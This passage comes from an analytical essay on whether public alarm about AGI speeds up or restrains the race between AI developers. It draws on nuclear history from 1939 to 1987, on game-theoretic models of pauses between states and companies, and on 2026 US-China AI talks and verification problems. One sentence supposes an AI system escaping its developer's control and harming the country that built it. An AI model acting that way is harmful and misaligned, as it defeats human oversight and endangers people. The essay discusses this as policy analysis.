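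The estimate of three days for each percentage point is more robust. It assumes that doubling the computing used for research makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. If doubling the computing also doubled the speed of research, each point would still save only about 0.15 months, or four to five days. The figure stays low because computing doubles every six months, so a laboratory that holds back now will have far more computing later.

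The model stops working if the racing takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then leads the laboratories to settle on 50%. With a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals use 50% does better either by slowing almost to a stop or by racing flat out. The model also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who thinks the risk is that low even at full speed can't use the calibration.

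The model also leaves out foreign rivals and revenue from customers, although a real company that gave 95% of its computing to research would soon run short of money. It assumes that computing grows at a fixed rate whatever investors or governments do. A government crash programme would raise that rate, perhaps by ordering power stations and chip factories on a scale that companies can't finance. The saturation in the model therefore applies only to companies, and it gives no reason to think that governments have reached their limit.

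## What did attention do before and during the nuclear arms race?

Several governments heard about the atomic bomb before any of them was trying hard to build one. Public alarm rose again when the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. The nuclear record can therefore test the idea, close to the saturation argument, that attention fuels a race that has barely begun but helps restrain one that is already intense.

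### The first warnings, 1939–1942

In January 1939 German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, then tried to keep physicists quiet and to alert the US government. Katja Grace examined both efforts in a case study that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises.

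Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing a paper about the neutrons that fission releases. These neutrons can split more atoms, so a chain reaction is possible if fission releases enough of them. Grace concludes that the paper led several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. It did so by giving specialists new information, not by drawing attention to an idea they already had.

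Szilard's warning to the government achieved less. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but Grace finds that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

A British study had a much larger effect. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. The British government formed the MAUD Committee of six physicists to check their calculation. In July 1941 the committee reported that 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb would take two or three years. According to the historian David Holloway, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (recorded in 2018),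 Churchill decided to build a bomb because of the report, and Roosevelt, after a briefing in October 1941, told his science adviser to go ahead and explore it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the start of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to that month. Einstein's letter had said that a bomb might be possible, whereas the MAUD report gave an amount of uranium and a date within the expected length of the war.

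A spy sent the same report to Moscow, also in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it. German troops were advancing on the city, a bomb three years away could not help stop them, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge nuclear research. He had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. The papers were missing because physicists were withholding their results. For example, the discoverers of plutonium had sent two letters to *Physical Review*, but the details weren't published until after the war (recounted in an *Inference* review of a history of nuclear secrecy). This case fits Bostrom's point that guarding an idea can draw attention to its value.

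The letter alone may have changed nothing, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Stalin also had intelligence about British and German work. In September 1942 he ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. This became a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who struggled to recruit anyone while the country was at war.

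Germany had the earliest warning, since its own chemists had discovered fission, but it chose not to build a bomb. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. Historians still argue over whether Heisenberg held back on purpose, miscalculated or wasn't eager. Szilard had written to Roosevelt because he feared a German bomb, but Germany made little effort to build one.

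### Hiroshima and the Soviet crash programme

By the summer of 1945 Stalin knew a great deal about the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who spied for Moscow, had supplied a detailed description of the bomb's design, and agents had reported that it would be tested in July. But the Soviet project was still small. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people early that year, and in May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory.

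The United States destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. On August 20 Stalin signed a decree that made the Soviet bomb project a crash programme, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and the government didn't yet know where it would find enough uranium. The following January he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the programme, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Hiroshima also prompted Britain to restart the bomb project it had paused during the war.

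Hiroshima's effect on Stalin is the clearest nuclear example of an attention hazard. Soviet leaders had known for almost three years that a bomb was probably feasible. Hiroshima proved that it worked and showed that it was more destructive than they had expected, but it mainly made the bomb matter more to Stalin, who feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. He would probably have got a bomb eventually without Hiroshima, because Soviet physicists were strong and their project was already growing. Holloway thinks, though, that the project would have moved more slowly without foreign intelligence.

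The bombing of Hiroshima was an act of war, so its effect on Stalin is weak evidence of what a speech or report would have done. The MAUD report did reach him, but it led only to a small laboratory, and that took a year and intelligence from a second source.

### The short opening for international control

In 1944, before anyone had used the bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent an arms race by urging Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate international control. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began *Stalin and the Bomb* but had abandoned it by the time he finished, because he doubts that Stalin or Truman would have treated the bomb as a common threat.

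After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. Between October and December 1945 about thirty of them went to Washington to lobby, and others gave interviews, wrote articles and spoke on the radio. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure made President Truman commit the United States to the principle of international control before his secretary of state had sought anything from Moscow in return.

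Public opinion was muddled, however. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In October 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, so campaigners had broad support for their aim. But only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, which could have enforced such an agreement.

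Their ideas still reached official policy. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, finished a plan for the US government. Under the plan, a UN authority would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as the American representative to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan stricter. He added swift punishment for violators, removed the Soviet Union's Security Council veto, and required a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. On June 14 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment).

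Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its bombs within three months. Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. The American plan won ten votes in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The two powers had distrusted each other since early 1945, both came to use the talks for propaganda, and both continued their bomb programmes throughout. According to the New York Review of Books, Stalin suspected a scheme for a permanent American monopoly and would have refused even if he had kept his veto. If so, more campaigning in the United States could not have produced an agreement.

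Accounts also differ on how long the opening lasted. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, puts its end in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had, which would have left campaigners less than a year.

Attention to the bomb also worked against control that year. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies were after atomic secrets, possibly after a tip from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The stories strengthened support for military control of atomic energy and weakened support for cooperation. Even some scientists backed away when they heard rumours that Congress would investigate them.

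### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

The next shock, the Soviet atomic test of 1949, sped up a race that was already under way. It surprised most American planners, and the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The US government had already run one crash programme, but it still had room to go much faster. The two sides together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

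During the 1950s people also became alarmed about fallout, the radioactive debris that open-air nuclear tests scatter over great distances. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, writes that President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals to a halt in testing. Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that talks had to put testing first. Both superpowers suspended their tests in 1958.

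The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. Lawmakers and the military pressed President Kennedy to respond, and the United States was testing again within two weeks. Adrian Fisher, an arms control official under Kennedy, later recalled that public pressure, including pickets outside the White House, had delayed the return to testing (New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist*). But this effect was small compared with the testing that followed. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

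In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following July they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The negotiators needed only 12 days because they left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

Sources disagree about what led to the test ban treaty. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that fear of fallout finally created enough pressure to force negotiations, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the Cuban Missile Crisis more credit. Protest probably wasn't enough by itself, since it had gone on for years without producing a treaty. But the crisis was about missiles in Cuba, so it doesn't explain why the two leaders then turned to testing. Knopf's account does explain this, because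 protest had already made a test ban the main subject of the talks.

The treaty removed the fallout, which people could see as a danger to their own families, but left much of the arms race in place. Testing continued underground, and France and China did not sign.

### The freeze and the 1987 missile treaty

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal became the nuclear freeze campaign. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, places with about a third of the American electorate voted on the freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against.

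President Reagan, who was expanding the nuclear arsenal, took the campaign seriously. A White House group worked to counter it, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. But he also changed his language, saying repeatedly from April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

The United States never adopted the freeze. The House passed a resolution for it, the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won re-election in 1984. But in 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

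Lawrence Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit. He argues that it limited Reagan's options and influenced Gorbachev, who often met its leaders. On their advice, Gorbachev dropped his demand that the United States give up Reagan's planned missile defence before the two sides could agree on missiles in Europe, which opened the way to the treaty (History News Network).

Jeffrey Knopf makes a weaker claim, that protest can put arms control on the agenda and later help a treaty through the Senate but has little influence on what negotiators agree in between. In his account, the freeze campaign made Reagan's officials open talks earlier than they had intended. Knopf also ran a statistical test on American decisions to enter strategic weapons talks during the Cold War, and found that protest was a significant cause (Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*).

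Others credit the 1987 INF Treaty to the leaders, the missiles or boycotts. The historian Melvyn Leffler emphasises Reagan's sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons and the trust he built with Gorbachev. Stephan Kieninger points out that NATO's policy since 1979 had rested on the belief that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up. On this view, the missiles that protesters opposed gave Moscow a reason to bargain. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* objects that visible protest had died down long before 1987. The campaign group instead credits boycotts of weapons companies, a tactic it promotes.

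Knopf's narrower claim is the best supported. The timing objection doesn't refute it, because protest can open talks that others finish years later, and the claim is compatible with Reagan's sincerity and with NATO's build-up. Wittner and Knopf both took part in antinuclear protests, which is a reason to check their conclusions against other evidence. White House records support them on one point. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes an April 1982 memo in which the national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity.

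Maar also describes how Reagan's 1983 launch of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles, let him take over the campaign's momentum. The campaign had asked both sides to stop building weapons, but it may have made a large new weapons programme more attractive politically.

### Does the pattern hold?

The nuclear record gives only partial support to the idea that early attention feeds a race and late attention restrains it.

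| What drew attention | How hard the audience was racing | What followed | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Not at all | A committee with little later effect | No |
| MAUD report in London and Washington, 1941 | Small studies | The Manhattan Project | Yes |
| MAUD report in Moscow, 1941 | Not at all | Nothing for almost a year | No |
| Flyorov's letter, 1942 | Not at all | Perhaps a small project | Partly |
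| Hiroshima, 1945 | Stalin had a small project | A crash programme | Yes |
| Scientists' campaign, 1945–46 | The United States led and the Soviet Union was rushing | An offer but no agreement | No |
| Soviet test, 1949 | Both sides were building bombs | The American hydrogen bomb | No |
| Alarm over fallout, to 1963 | Very hard | A ban on some tests | Partly |
| Freeze campaign, 1980s | Very hard | Earlier talks, and a disputed share in a treaty | Partly |

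The two cases that clearly fit the pattern matter a great deal because they preceded the two largest bomb programmes. But the failures show that early attention leads to action only when its audience has the means to act and a reason to hurry. In October 1941, the MAUD report gave Churchill and Roosevelt reason to think a bomb could be ready before the war ended, but nothing in it could help Stalin save Moscow.

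The content of each alarm explains its effect better than its timing. The MAUD report, Hiroshima, the Soviet test of 1949 and Sputnik in 1957 made leaders think that a rival had, or could soon have, a decisive advantage. The race accelerated after each, whether it had barely started or was already fierce. Bohr, the atomic scientists, the opponents of fallout and the freeze campaigners warned of a danger to everyone. None of their warnings clearly sped up the race, although Reagan's missile defence programme comes close to being an exception. Only the fallout and freeze campaigns, which came later, helped to produce an agreement, so timing may still determine whether a warning of shared danger achieves anything.

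There are too few cases to be confident of this, and the cases influenced one another. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet test would not have come when it did in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed everything after it. They recommend studying how leaders reacted at each step and giving less weight to the final outcome.

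The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. The events of 1945 and 1946 fit this, because American voters could press Truman to offer concessions while nobody could press Stalin. Gorbachev is the main exception. Western campaigners influenced him because he was willing to meet them, and Stalin would not have been.

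### How AGI differs

Restraint may have become easier late in the nuclear race because additional weapons no longer added much security. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the strategic value of further nuclear weapons levels off once a country can strike back after any attack. They see no such plateau for AI. If a better model always gives its owner an advantage, public pressure for a limit will face stronger resistance than it did in 1963 or 1987.

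Private companies develop most AI, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Attention to AGI can therefore create competitors much more easily. Flyorov had to persuade Stalin because no Soviet physicist could raise money and start a rival bomb project, while Altman and Musk needed no government's permission to start OpenAI. But companies have to obey national laws, so voters could win limits on the leading American developers without first getting China to agree, whereas the freeze campaign had asked both superpowers to stop together. AI also brings in far more money than nuclear technology did in the 1940s, which gives companies more reason to fight such limits.

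Hiroshima made the power of the bomb plain to everyone. Nothing comparable has happened with AGI, so people who warn about it mostly have to argue from theory and from smaller failures. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI accidents are harder to picture than a nuclear explosion and can sound far-fetched. The lack of a Hiroshima makes caution harder to spread, but it also means no government has had the kind of shock that made Stalin order a crash programme.

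Governments might also draw a different lesson from an AGI disaster than Stalin drew from Hiroshima. Hiroshima showed that the bomb was deadly to a country that didn't have one, and Stalin concluded that he needed his own. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and harmed the country that built it, other governments would have less reason to want the same system. If the first dramatic event were instead a successful AI-enabled attack on a rival, governments would probably react much as Stalin did.

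Verification is harder for AI too. Zaidi and Dafoe think that one country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than its progress in AI, and that controlling nuclear materials would disrupt industry less than controlling AI would. The 1963 negotiators got their treaty by leaving out the tests they couldn't agree how to inspect, and it still ended most fallout. But an AI agreement that left out whatever was hard to inspect might miss the most dangerous work, such as research that makes models more capable without a large, visible training run.

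## Can attention produce an agreement to slow down?

Public alarm about nuclear weapons helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty, but in 1946 it led only to a proposal that was never adopted. Alarm about AGI could also fail to produce an agreement. People who think AGI is dangerous can vote, donate and protest, but if no rule results, developers will continue at the same speed, as will any rivals the publicity drew into the race. How much good attention does therefore depends heavily on how achievable an agreement is.

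An agreement could reduce risk so much that even a small increase in its chances would justify some extra racing. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, so a campaign that adds half a point of risk by encouraging racers breaks even if it makes such a rule 0.7 points more likely. For a less dangerous takeoff, Gan's figure is 21 points, and the campaign would have to make the rule 2.4 points more likely to break even. If the campaign can't change the chance of a rule, it only adds risk.

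Some heads of AI companies say they would accept a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support one if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Three models from 2026 examine when such an agreement could hold.

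### When a pause serves each country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often accept that every country might be better off if all of them paused, but object that each country would still gain by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work.

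Each state either races or pauses. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses takes every precaution and gives up 0.15 of its capability. Luck also affects who wins, so the stronger state doesn't always win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be far worse than a win is good.

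For two equally strong states, a pause is stable, provided each expects the other to pause, when

C ≥ ½ × W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) − 1

Each state pauses even if it expects the other to race when

C ≥ ½ × s × W/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, is 0.85. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. These formulas give the following thresholds.

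| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Both states would rather have the pause, but each fears that the other will race while it waits.

In the first row, a warning that raises C from 1 to 2 makes a pause possible but doesn't bring one about. Raising C further, from 2 to 8, leaves both racing and pausing stable. In that range, diplomacy can bring about a pause that more alarm can't.

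A message about the prize has the opposite effect. C is how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of a safe win, so it halves if leaders come to value winning twice as much. If C falls from 3 to 1.5, the two states can no longer agree to pause, even though they think a disaster would be just as bad as before. Telling leaders that the route to superintelligence is clear has a similar effect because it lowers σ. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the first threshold doubles from 0.8 to 1.6.

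The results change if one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the ground a state loses by pausing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Once C passes 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing until C passes 3.6, since racing is its best chance of catching up. Between these values, only the leader pauses, but it still wins 62% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other. Equally matched states do this only when C is above 8.9.

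In this model, if the United States is the leader, the main obstacle to a joint pause is China's opinion of the danger. A campaign that alarms only Americans could still lower the risk by making the United States more careful, but China would keep racing.

Roussel and colleagues make a pause look easier than it would be. When both states pause in their model, one of them still wins superintelligence, safely and without delay. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and leaders who face elections might value it less as a result. They acknowledge that the states in their model move only once and that domestic politics could keep leaders from pursuing the long-term national interest.

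They also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. Their examples of government action all date from 2023 and 2024, and include President Biden's 2023 executive order and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Their polls measure public opinion, while the C in the model belongs to whoever decides for the state. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the optimistic reading of the trend deserves some caution.

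### When companies could slow down without a law

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops the assumption that players choose only once. Its two companies can switch at any moment to any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

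A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Let h be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate at which disaster strikes. Starting level with each other and with safety, the companies behave as follows:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), they race, and no lasting slowdown is stable.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g) × α, they may race or keep to the safe speed.
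- If h is above (1 − g) × α, keeping to the safe speed is stable and perpetual racing is not.

The lower cutoff compares racing together with slowing down together. Two racing companies outpace safety by 1 − g, and each step they take together raises their profits by α − β, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the danger is smaller than this extra profit growth, both prefer to race. The upper cutoff applies to a company whose rival will race regardless. That company loses the full α for each step it gives up, so the danger must be greater for it to slow down.

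Suppose the danger is 0.9 and doesn't grow as the companies pull further ahead of safety. The first row below uses values from the paper's examples, and each other row changes one of those values.

| Situation | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | What is stable when h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Racing or the safe speed |
| Own progress pays more (α = 3) | 1 | 1.5 | Racing only |
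| Rival's progress hurts more (β = 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | Racing or the safe speed |
| Safety advances faster (g = 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.2 | The safe speed only |

In the first situation, a warning that raises h from 0.4 to 0.6 makes it possible for the companies to slow down together. A warning that raises h from 0.9 to 1.1 ends perpetual racing, because a company would then slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

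The effect of a message about the prize depends on its content. Telling companies that AI will be ten times as profitable at every stage changes nothing in this model, because a disaster would then destroy ten times as much profit. Telling them that each further step multiplies their income raises α and can rule out a slowdown. Telling them that the leader's earnings will rise sharply beyond an approaching threshold has the same effect.

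The last row suggests that attention can also help by bringing money and people into safety research. This raises g, which makes companies better prepared and more willing to slow down. But when the danger grows steadily with the distance beyond safety, racing can remain stable however fast safety research goes.

The companies in the model don't need a court to enforce the slowdown. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as both always have, and both race forever after any breach. This threat is enough to stop them from breaking the agreement if both would do better by slowing down than by racing. The Baruch Plan failed partly over how to punish violators. This kind of agreement avoids that problem, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

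### Secrecy and distrust

Companies can't see everything their rivals do, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. When *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds such a delay, a company can break the agreement and race unseen until it releases its new models, and by then its rival can't catch up.

Above the upper cutoff, the slowdown holds regardless of the delay. Between the cutoffs, it can hold only if the delay is short enough, and the maximum delay depends on the danger. With the values in the table's first row and the paper's discount rate, raising h from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the maximum delay about seven times as long. A campaign that persuades developers of the danger therefore makes an agreement less dependent on perfect inspection.

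Some safety measures lengthen the delay. For example, releasing a model to selected partners first protects the public but also hides the company's progress from rivals. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from METR, could make that progress visible without a public release.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies distrust in a model where a company that stops can't start again. Stopping ends the additional danger, and the company keeps earning from the technology it already has. If its rival has stopped, a company continues only while the growth in profit from further development exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, if another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of ending them, it continues, but it stops when the monthly risk reaches 2%.

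If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the stopping point set by that rule, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see it and then prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects stopping to influence the other in time.

A company may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. If the companies have little trust in each other, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever, and halving the odds that the rival would never stop cuts the upper limit on that probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

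This gives campaigners a reason to be careful about how they describe the other side. An article can be accurate about the danger of AGI and still make a pause harder to reach if it convinces readers that China, or a particular company, will never stop. Evidence that Beijing may not be racing for AGI makes a pause easier to reach.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the talks began.

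On September 26, the governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)) and said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), though Xinhua's report still used "artificial intelligence". The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

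Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warning each other of a serious AI incident (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two days before the leaders met, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

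Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for humans to keep control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

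BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader understanding on managing AI safety. This may refer to the same pledge, since Bessent also spoke of "other safeguards" for military AI without listing them. The article also reports that Trump said the two leaders were strongly interested in superintelligence but had not discussed exactly what it meant. News reports describe the leaders' conversation but no separate session of the dialogue, so it isn't clear whether officials have started exchanging testing methods.

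None of these commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. The military pledge would keep a person involved in an attack, but both countries could still build the most powerful models they can. Bessent himself said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He had evidently heard that AI could be dangerous, and took that as a reason both to talk to China and to stay ahead of it.

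Rivalry between the US and China continued around the meeting. On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Disputes over chips and export controls remained when the leaders parted (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the two countries' fragile détente. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

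The American government has also sought promises from companies. Its September agreement with six of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no limit on speed, but its outside audits could still help make a slowdown possible. If auditors told the other signatories, and not just the company being audited, how far each company's internal models had advanced, a secret breach of a slowdown would be discovered sooner and so be less attractive.

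### The Paris, UN and British proposals

Other governments have moved faster than Washington and Beijing but have less power to slow the race. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

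António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on November 23 to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Countries do not have to act on his request.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will seek support for it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact is so far a plan for negotiations, but the G20, unlike the Paris Call, includes both the United States and China.

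If timelines are short, these dates matter as much as the contents. A framework that countries agree on in late 2027 would still need laws, inspectors and time for companies to adapt. On Kokotajlo's November estimate, most of that work might come too late.

Attention can do different things for each proposal. It can push a government that has already signed to treat "where appropriate" as "always", which takes a domestic law or a regulator's decision. It can't easily get Beijing to sign, because Chinese leaders don't answer to the voters whom Western campaigners reach. The Paris signatories could start by adopting binding rules for themselves, but they include neither of the two states that host most of the leading developers.

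### What inspectors would have to see

If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, they would first have to decide what to measure. Computing power is the most visible candidate, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity at one site or a few linked sites. Inspectors would need a register of advanced chips, a way to check where the chips are, and a way to tell whether a data centre is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

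An agreement that counted only the chips on each country's own soil would miss those rented abroad. The Commerce Department extended its curbs to overseas data centres because a Chinese company can use chips in another country without importing any. An agreement would therefore have to cover the countries that host rented computing, or oblige cloud companies everywhere to report their largest customers.

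Progress that comes from better methods is harder to detect, because a laboratory can find a more efficient training recipe through many small experiments. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and perhaps to research records, to notice it. Each government would then have to let people its rival trusts into its companies, some of which do classified work, and those people could take the companies' most valuable secrets with them when they leave. Governments might more easily accept evaluators from a third country who report only whether a company has exceeded an agreed limit.

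Inspections would also have to be frequent. If the safe speed is half of full speed, a company that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a yearly inspection could miss a breach large enough to change their order.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a slowdown that ends forever after one breach, and its companies never mistake innocent behaviour for cheating. Real inspectors would make such mistakes, perhaps over a new data centre that serves hospitals or a jump in a model's scores that comes from a better test. An agreement that ended at the first suspicion wouldn't last long, so the parties would need a way to ask questions before they retaliate. The incident channel that Trump and Xi promised could become one, though its announced purpose is to warn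 the other side about accidents.

Partial openness can also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first destroy an agreement to stop early, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped would rather wait and stop second. Speeding up detection further restores the agreement. In their model, stopping is permanent, so the result may matter less for a pause that either side can reverse, but it is a reason not to assume that more monitoring always helps.

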